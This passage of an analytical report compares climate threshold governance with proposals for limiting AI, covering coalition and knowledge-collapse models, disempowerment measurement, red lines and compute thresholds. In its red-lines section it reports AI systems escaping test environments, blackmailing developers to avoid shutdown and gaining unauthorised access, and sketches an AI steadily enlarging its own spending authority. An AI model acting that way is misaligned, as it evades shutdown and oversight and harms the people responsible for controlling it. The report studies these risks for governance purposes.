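| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

In the 145–155 games, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 20 chips wide instead of 10, every group suffered the loss, although players were more honest than they were with a 100-chip range.

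Estimates of the warming threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic currents range from 1.4°C to 8°C. Discouragingly for climate science, research could make that range several times narrower without making governments any more willing to cooperate.

A warning that arrives late might also fail. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people, who contributed money over ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90% of what they had left if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% contributed at least $120.

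Other groups started with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $84–156, only 40% of groups reached $120. When it narrowed the range to $108–132, 70% did, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement over 30% was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for the middle of the range and accepted the remaining risk.

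### What naming an uncertain danger achieves

A third experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a declaration of danger by itself. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared games with no threshold, an uncertain threshold and a known threshold. In the games without a threshold, each chip still brought a small benefit, but there was no sudden loss to avoid.

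| Game | Average chips bought by a group | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 49 | 100 |
| Threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 | 77 | 200 |
| Threshold at 150 | 151 | 150 |

Barrett and Dannenberg found in an experiment that the ten groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed over 50% more than groups facing none. They conclude that climate negotiators were right to emphasise danger, because doing so probably increased the cuts that countries made. But nine of these ten groups still contributed so little that they were certain to suffer the loss. Groups with an uncertain threshold also fell further short of what they needed to contribute than groups with no threshold did.

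The three Barrett and Dannenberg papers report the same results for the known threshold and for the widest range, so they appear to describe the same games rather than independent confirmations. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a separate test and found a milder effect. Groups that faced an uncertain threshold contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 for groups that knew it. Playing over ten rounds may have helped, since people could see whether others were keeping their word.

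Students with equal amounts of money are also a poor model of governments, which differ in wealth and answer to voters and industries. The games still help explain why the 2°C limit worked more like the uncertain threshold than the known threshold of 150 chips, even though governments had agreed on a precise number. Players who knew the threshold cooperated because they were certain to lose €15 if they bought 149 chips, but no government expects a sudden loss at 2.01°C that it would escape at 1.99°C.

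Players who did not know the threshold pledged an average of 16 chips each but bought about eight. Governments have likewise pledged less than their temperature goal requires, and their current policies fall short of the pledges.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol reduced ozone-depleting gases by restricting the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It set no measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere, so governments solved the ozone problem without first agreeing how much ozone loss was dangerous.

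Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to trade restrictions against countries that stayed outside the treaty. Suppose a country would save $3 million a year by not joining. If only a few small countries have joined, their restrictions might cost it $1 million, so it stays out. Once most of its trading partners have joined, the restrictions might cost it $5 million, so it does better to join. Each country therefore has reason to join if it expects the others to. In the games with a known threshold, the sudden loss from crossing it gave players that incentive, while the governments that drafted the Montreal Protocol created it through the trade restrictions.

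Kyoto had no penalty comparable to Montreal's, and the United States could stay out without losing any trade. This difference in design probably does not fully explain why Montreal was more successful. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and they could switch to substitutes. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so restrictions on goods made with them would affect nearly all trade and hurt the countries that imposed them. A trade penalty might help a climate treaty, but Montreal's success is not evidence that it would work as well or cost as little.

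Technology standards can create a similar incentive without a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that limits how much oil tankers release into the sea. As more countries adopt its tanker standard, each remaining country gains more by adopting it.

### What a threshold for AI would change by itself

Declaring a threshold for the loss of human influence would probably lead governments to measure and discuss that loss, and some might delegate less to AI than they otherwise would. The climate record and the games give little reason to expect more from the declaration alone. Because so little is known about where the danger lies, governments would resemble the players who faced the widest range of possible thresholds.

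The free-rider problem would vary by domain. A country that keeps its courts able to work without AI gets most of the benefit itself, whereas a country that cuts its CO2 emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. In the game, maintaining the courts would be like buying a chip that costs 10 cents and pays its buyer 50, which people would do without a treaty. A threshold alone would do least where competition is strongest, as it is among armies and exporting industries. For example, a bank that keeps human loan officers may lose customers to a cheaper foreign rival, while the benefit of having people who still understand lending is spread across society.

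The games may even overstate how well people would cooperate to avoid an AI catastrophe. All ten players would lose the same €15 if the group crossed the threshold, so they had a common interest in avoiding it. Rulers or AI company owners who gained from other people's loss of influence would have no reason to stay below the threshold, even if scientists could locate it exactly.

Governments could try to create incentives like those that made the Montreal Protocol and MARPOL work. For example, they could agree to buy AI for public services only from suppliers that hand over all records in a readable form and support regular periods of manual operation. A supplier might ignore one small country that asked for this, but if twenty countries asked, most suppliers would probably offer it, and other countries could then demand it at little extra cost. Trade penalties would be harder to use, because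 the countries furthest ahead in AI may also be those that need the least from the others.

The dispute over Kyoto also suggests how to test whether such a rule works. Governments would need several years of data on delegation from before the rule, so that researchers could tell a change from an existing trend. They would also need some comparable places to adopt the rule later than others, because if every country adopted the same AI threshold on the same day, researchers would again have no comparison group.

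## Two models of a threshold in the loss of human influence

In the first half of 2026, researchers published two mathematical models that each contain a definite threshold. One, from the research organisation RAND, tracks who has the power to settle a group's decisions. The other, by three economists and engineers at MIT, describes how shared knowledge could shrink when people rely on AI advice.

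### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any member. They propose three measures:

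1. the distribution of decisive coalitions;
2. the size of the minimal coalitions;
3. the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many members are humans and how many are AI systems.

A committee of five that decides by majority can illustrate these measures. Any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee always has ten minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time:

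| AI members | Fewest humans in any minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions without humans | Average humans per minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

After two replacements, every minimal coalition still includes a human. After the third, the AI systems can settle any decision by themselves, and the two remaining humans need AI support to settle one. The average number of humans per minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with every replacement, so someone who watched only that average would not notice anything different about the third.

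How much this matters depends on whether the AI systems vote together. Suppose the two remaining humans agree with each other and each AI system votes by coin toss. The humans then get their way seven times in eight, because they need only one of the three AI votes. If the AI systems are copies of one model that always vote alike, the humans' votes make no difference, and they get their way only half the time.

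Identical copies also change the number of coalitions, because they act as one member with several votes. With two copies and three humans, there are four minimal coalitions: the AI with any one of the three humans, or all three humans together. With three copies, the only minimal coalition is the AI alone.

The third replacement is a sharp threshold, but not a tipping threshold like those proposed for ice sheets, because it does not cause a fourth and taking back one seat would restore the human majority. Taking back a seat could become harder if the committee chose its own members by majority vote, since two humans would need an AI system to vote with them, while three could do it alone.

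### Three pathways and an end state

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI reduces human influence over collective decisions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do on the committee. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Agenda control is the hardest to detect. Suppose five people choose a contractor from a shortlist of two that an AI system drew up from 20 bids. All ten minimal coalitions are human, but none can choose any of the other 18 bidders. To detect this, an observer would have to ask which coalitions could secure each of the 20 bids, not just count votes on the final two. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people would not know about the options AI had excluded.

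In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has only one member, social choice theory calls that member a dictator. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses the same term in its work on combining conflicting beliefs. The committee with three identical AI systems has reached this end state for its own decisions, although two people still attend and vote.

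A single minimal coalition does not always mean that people have lost influence. For example, a jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all 12 jurors. Judging whether people have lost influence therefore requires knowing who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state: AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but counting coalitions shows only who can decide today. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations separately assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise.

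### Minimum levels of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary by domain.

On the five-member committee, requiring every decisive coalition to include at least one human would allow up to two AI members, while requiring at least two humans would allow only one. The stricter rule works like a precautionary boundary, because humans would still hold a majority if the committee exceeded its limit by one AI member.

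A government could also keep three AI members and require four votes out of five. Every decisive coalition would then include a human, but the two humans could block decisions only by acting together and could not adopt any by themselves. A participation threshold should therefore specify whether people need the power to block decisions or to make them.

This kind of threshold is easier to check than a temperature limit. Anyone with the membership list and the voting rules can see a formal breach immediately, whereas scientists may need years to confirm that long-term warming has passed 1.5°C.

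### How accurate advice could reduce shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge from context-specific knowledge. Good decisions usually need both. In medicine, general knowledge includes how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge includes a particular patient's symptoms.

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. She benefits directly from understanding the patient, but what she adds to general knowledge mostly benefits other doctors. If an AI system can assess the patient accurately, she has less reason to work through the case herself. Her decision today may improve, but future doctors inherit less general knowledge.

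The model measures the stock of general knowledge, $X$, by how precisely a community can estimate general facts about the world. The world keeps changing, so old knowledge becomes less useful. From one cohort of people to the next, the stock changes according to

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's learning effort, $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast the world changes.

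People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gained them personally:

$$e^{\alpha-1} = \Delta_X \lambda_I\, G(X)\, g(Y), \qquad Y = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A$$

The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and $\alpha$ controls how steeply that burden rises. $Y$ is how precisely a person understands their own case, the sum of what they knew beforehand ($\sigma^{-2}$), what they learn through effort ($\lambda_I e$) and the accuracy of the AI advice ($\tau_A$). $G(X)$ is the chance that their general knowledge is accurate enough to use, and $g(Y)$ is the benefit of slightly more precision about the case, which shrinks as $Y$ grows. $\Delta_X$ is the extra value of getting both the general facts and the particular case right.

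People therefore put less effort into learning when AI is more accurate, and more when there is more general knowledge. This creates a feedback loop in which a smaller stock of knowledge makes learning less worthwhile, so people learn less and the stock shrinks further.

The feedback's strength depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. When the stock $X$ is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, but the effort people make is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If such a stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort. With an elasticity of 3, people still make 35% of their previous effort. With an elasticity of 5, they make only 18%, which is less than the quarter needed, so the stock keeps shrinking.

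When the elasticity is below 4, better AI still reduces the long-run stock of knowledge, but knowledge recovers from any level above zero. When it is above 4, there can be a tipping threshold in the strict sense, a critical stock below which knowledge declines even if AI gets no better.

The numbers below illustrate it with an elasticity of 5 and arbitrary values for the other parameters: $\Sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$, $\lambda_I$ and $\Delta_X$ are all 1, and $\lambda_G I$ is 40,000. On this scale the stock cannot exceed 1, and AI advice with an accuracy of 1 would be as informative as what people already knew about their own case.

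| AI accuracy | Critical stock | Stable stock above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | Every stock declines | None |

As AI accuracy rises, the stable stock falls and the critical stock rises, until they meet at about 0.24 when accuracy is about 0.25. If accuracy rises any further, the only resting point is zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse.

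### A moratorium followed by a cap

In the model, a moderately accurate AI can make people better off in the long run, but a very accurate one makes them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who can add noise to AI advice. If the stock has fallen too low, the best policy is a temporary moratorium on the advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

With the illustrative numbers, a cap on AI accuracy might not be enough. Suppose accuracy has been 0.3 for so long that the stock of knowledge has fallen to 0.05. Capping accuracy at 0.2 would not reverse the decline, because the critical stock at that accuracy is 0.08. A moratorium lowers the critical stock to 0.01, so knowledge starts to recover. After about seven cohorts, the stock passes 0.08, and a cap of 0.2 can then sustain it. If the stock had already fallen below 0.01, even a complete moratorium would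 fail, which is an extreme form of hysteresis.

Acemoglu and colleagues also calculate the ratio of the best cap to the collapse threshold, which approaches $1/\alpha$ when very many people pool their knowledge. A critical stock exists only if $\alpha$ is below 1.25, so the best cap is then more than 80% of the collapse threshold. The margin is thin, and the calculation assumes that the regulator knows exactly where the threshold lies, so a precautionary boundary would have to be lower.

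Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that governments could impose a cap on AI accuracy. No company gains by making its own product worse, a country that leads in AI has little interest in limiting it, and accuracy is hard to define across many tasks. They prefer better ways of pooling human knowledge, which always raise welfare in the model and make collapse less likely.

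They seem right that pooling is the more practical policy, because people can benefit from it without giving up accurate advice. But the gains diminish quickly. For very large communities, the collapse threshold rises with the logarithm of $I$, so growing from one million people to ten million raises it by about as much as growing from ten million to a hundred million.

### Which assumptions produce the threshold

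An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because it means that a 10% fall in the payoff to learning would cut effort by more than a third. That might happen on a forum where people answer questions voluntarily, but it is less likely in medicine, where training is compulsory and doctors are liable for their mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that professional standards make effort less elastic, but they do not measure it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap in the model.

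The basic model also assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. This makes sense for a doctor who can't interpret the advice she receives. It is less convincing when an AI system has the general knowledge and carries out the treatment itself, since the patient could recover even if nobody understood why.

Another assumption is that people gain nothing personally from adding to general knowledge, so their contributions are a by-product of solving their own problems. If people can contribute much the same amount while putting less effort into their own cases, collapse requires an even higher elasticity. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical, non-overlapping generations, and argues that including older people would change its results on stability.

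The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge of its own is already false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to biologists everywhere. They add that AI can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so each hour of human effort contributes more.

Acemoglu and colleagues examine both possibilities. If AI makes pooling more effective, knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. If AI steadily produces new general knowledge, that knowledge no longer falls to zero, but a society could still get stuck with little of it. In both cases, more accurate advice still discourages people from learning.

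The stock of general knowledge in this extension combines what people and AI discover, so a society could have plenty of it while hardly anyone learned enough to use it without AI. New discoveries by AI might prevent a collapse of knowledge but leave people less able to judge or reverse AI's decisions.

### Measuring influence instead of AI use

Figures on AI adoption are relatively easy to collect, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that they do not distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone writes software with AI, programmers may simply be getting more done. Boudreaux told RAND that his own agency had grown in many ways, because he could now build apps and simulations he had never expected to make. One remedy is to combine adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with AI users.

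Formal voting power has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same while people lose influence. Five humans who approve whatever an AI system recommends would score perfectly on all three coalition measures.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. If an AI system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases and reviewers override 20 recommendations, they may have caught every mistake, or they may have rejected 20 sound recommendations and missed all 20 mistakes. If they override only five the next year, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Organisations could distinguish these cases by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

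Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring people's actual experience in *Who's in Charge?*. They used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Loss of skill alone did not count. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars may be no less able to go where they want.

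Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but was more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, since the kind of people giving ratings may also have changed. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, which suggests that satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect the problem.

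The study provides useful evidence about individuals but little about collective influence. A person could receive excellent advice and act on their own values while an automated government ignored everything they wanted. The study also covers only one company's product.

Some projects try to monitor society more broadly. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators and news about AI's role in the economy, culture and other social systems. But more AI influence does not necessarily mean less human influence, and an indicator of AI's current role does not show whether people could take that role back. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how much power different actors have to shape AI. It could help show whether a few companies are gaining influence at everyone else's expense, which a count of humans and AI systems would not reveal. However, measuring power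 among AI companies, governments and users does not show whether people can still run a court or a tax office.

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to record the human composition of decisive coalitions over time. Boudreaux says they are also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. These could fill part of the gap if they also covered agenda control, planted errors and the ability to work without AI.

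### What data would test the models

Three members of a five-member committee form a majority by definition. The RAND model could still be wrong if crossing the threshold doesn't change what the group decides, or if people can easily cross back.

Researchers could study lending or benefits panels that gave seats to AI at different times. They would need data on each member's preference before discussion, the options that AI removed beforehand, and the final decision. If the AI systems voted together, human preferences should start losing much more often after AI gained a majority, but the change should be smaller if the systems voted independently. If the AI members usually agreed with the humans, outcomes might not change, but that would not prove that the humans still had power. Regular periods without AI would test whether the loss of human influence could be reversed.

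The knowledge model requires an estimate of the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams, firms or places that adopt AI at different times, and tracking how much their members contribute to shared knowledge. They recognise that this would measure short-run behaviour, while collapse depends on how people respond over decades. They define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, but the critical value of 4 applies to the response of effort to its payoff, so researchers would also have to measure how much AI reduces that payoff.

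The best-known evidence does not settle whether the elasticity is high enough for collapse. Kallel and El Louadi report that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms less affected by it. If questions are a fair measure of learning effort, an elasticity of 5, which is in the range where collapse is possible, would explain the fall with only a 6% drop in the payoff to asking. An elasticity of 1, which is well outside that range, would require a 25% drop. Some of the discussion may also have moved to private chats, in which case people were still learning but sharing less.

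In the model, AI accuracy is fixed, but people's ability to make good use of AI advice declines. The equations therefore don't quite imply what Kallel and El Louadi argue is the model's most distinctive prediction, that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where general knowledge has declined. The better test is whether decisions made with AI get worse while the advice stays accurate, and whether they keep getting worse after AI stops improving.

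Researchers can calibrate such models, at least in narrow fields. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fitted a related model, of human capability and delegation, to four fields (education, medicine, navigation and aviation) and also found a critical threshold. To show that the threshold is real and not just a product of the equations, researchers would need to find a field where human skill fell below the estimated level and kept falling after reliance on AI had stopped rising.

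## International red lines for AI

The best-known proposals for international limits on AI don't need that kind of data, because they would prohibit specific AI behaviours or uses outright instead of setting a level. Scientists and campaigners have proposed these prohibitions, called red lines, since 2024, and the largest campaign asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. By early December governments had not agreed on a list.

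### From Beijing to the Global Call

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists, produced a statement in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
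3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The fifth line, on deception, protects the others because regulators can't rely on tests of a system that deceives its testers. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules met the common standard. This condition resembles the trade restrictions that gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol.

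In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, 20 organisations signed this voluntary pledge. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to identify thresholds that AI should not cross without effective safeguards.

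Each company chooses its own thresholds and may cross one once it has suitable protections. The Paris Agreement likewise lets each country set its own pledge, but anyone can compare the pledges with a shared temperature goal. The Seoul companies had no shared goal. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which campaigners published in September, objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and asks governments to replace these with a common threshold that independent experts can verify.

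The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Daron Acemoglu, whose model shows how shared knowledge could collapse, and Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of an IPCC working group. The signatories asked for "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement.

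The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats and doesn't endorse any particular one. Its examples include bans on uses, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and bans on behaviours, such as self-replication. Another example, the "termination principle", would prohibit any system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it.

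### Why the organisers avoided the word "extinction"

The organisers decided not to mention extinction because they expected that most of the heads of state and organisations they approached would then refuse to sign. They wrote instead about the growing difficulty of exerting "meaningful human control". Losing that control would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and according to the feedback they received, policymakers and the public found this loss of control more concrete than extinction.

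The choice also puts the danger earlier, when people might still act. But "meaningful human control" can refer to control over one AI system or to people's control over their society, and most of the campaign's examples concern the first. A country might be able to switch off every AI system it uses and still depend on all of them. The phrase seems to have attracted people who would disagree about its exact meaning, much as "dangerous" did in 1992.

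### What governments had done by December 2026

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. A UN meeting in July would produce a fuller list, and by December governments would either pass a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or start negotiating in a smaller group. The organisers' account of the campaign's progress mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement by governments.

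The UN meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva. On the opening day, the UN's new scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, a much broader agenda than a set of prohibitions.

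In the same month, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for red lines in September. Türk said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off is "too powerful".

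Two weeks later, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They mentioned recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not name any thresholds.

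On 29 September, AI executives signed an accord at the White House, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". Two weeks earlier, Guterres had warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The same doubt applies to this accord, which leaves companies to police themselves.

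In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to share information about serious incidents and develop common evaluation methods. The declaration does not list prohibited acts.

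Later that month, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The campaign's deadline was five weeks away, and Guterres was asking for a broader and vaguer agreement by late 2027.

Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the September call, and neither signed the Paris Declaration. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Yet they share the clearest red line so far. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This is a political understanding without inspections, but both sides have good reason to keep it because each would suffer from the other's mistake.

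Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well, since the leaders' statements followed a series of alarming incidents, though governments still made few binding commitments. A gradual loss of human influence might never produce such an incident.

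### Arms control or climate policy?

Proposals for AI red lines share some vocabulary with climate limits, such as "thresholds" and "intolerable" risk, but they cite other precedents. The IDAIS scientists point to the coordination that helped avert nuclear war. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists five arms treaties, on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on landmines, along with the Montreal Protocol, a UN declaration on human cloning and a treaty on the high seas. It doesn't cite the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement.

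Arms control is a better model for a ban than climate treaties are. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any use of a chemical weapon is a breach, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. Burning a tonne of coal doesn't breach any climate treaty, because the harm comes from total emissions. Campaigners also have reason to prefer treaties with visible results, and the results of the Kyoto Protocol are still disputed.

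Some of the campaign's precedents are less encouraging than they look. It cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that determined countries can agree on binding rules without the largest military powers. The treaty does show that, but it doesn't bind any country that has nuclear weapons. A red-lines treaty without the United States and China would have the same gap.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* compares Kyoto's binding targets with the voluntary pledges of Paris, and finds that most experts who compare AI governance with climate policy want a body like the IPCC for AI rather than a treaty. The closest existing body is the UN's scientific panel, which Guterres told the Security Council gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So climate governance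 plausibly influences how governments collect evidence about AI, but it resembles the red lines themselves only superficially.

### Losing influence without crossing a line

Most of the proposed lines forbid something that a particular system does or that a particular person does with it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that needs no such act. Five of the lines from the Beijing statement and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* illustrate the difference:

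| Line against | What would cross it | What could happen without crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | A system copies itself without approval | Ministries buy and install every copy |
| Power seeking | A system acts to increase its own influence unduly | Managers give it more authority because it works well |
| Deception | A system misleads regulators about its abilities | It answers truthfully, but fewer people know what to ask |
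| Mass manipulation | Someone uses a highly persuasive system to manipulate large populations | People choose AI-written news because they prefer it |
| Systems that people can't shut down | Nobody can switch the system off | Anyone can, but pensions would go unpaid |

The campaign's text warns of mass unemployment, but none of its example red lines deals with employment. Türk complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI, yet his two examples of AI being too powerful were an escape and a blackmail attempt.

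The red line against power seeking comes closest to covering a gradual process, but it is hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that a usable line needs one boundary for clearly acceptable behaviour and another for clearly unacceptable behaviour. Case studies can then narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because copying is an identifiable action. For power seeking, the article tentatively suggests banning actions that leave a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

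A red line that uses the word "substantially" permits small steps. Suppose an AI system that buys supplies for a hospital asks 200 times over ten years to raise its spending limit by 1%, and managers approve every request. No single increase is substantial, but the limit ends up more than seven times as high, since $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$. Regulators could catch this by comparing the limit with its value on a fixed date. They would then have to decide how large an increase is too large, which is the kind of question climate negotiators faced.

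In one of its examples, the campaign says that harms to children from AI can be "cumulative and may not be immediately visible", and it calls for assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. The same reasoning would apply to courts or tax offices, but the campaign doesn't extend it to them.

### Training compute as a numerical limit

Governments that set numerical thresholds for AI have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The IDAIS scientists proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that general-purpose models pose a systemic risk if their training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. A 2025 California law set its threshold at $10^{26}$.

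The appeal of compute is much like that of CO2 concentration, because it is a single quantity in a standard unit. Developers can also estimate it before training starts. For a common type of model, a rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 500 billion adjustable values and 30 trillion word fragments needs about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just under the Californian threshold.

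On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make compute thresholds look much less reliable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. A threshold of $10^{26}$ would therefore have missed most of one leading company's models that year. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

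In an online comment published the next day (*backslashN's Shortform*), BackslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a smaller group could train a dangerous model on unmonitored computers. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest may have used more compute. A compute threshold could still catch those, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

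A more serious problem with compute thresholds is that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year and would fall below the EU's threshold in roughly 15 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold or combine it with tests of what models can do, whereas the effect of a tonne of CO2 hardly changes over time.

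OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

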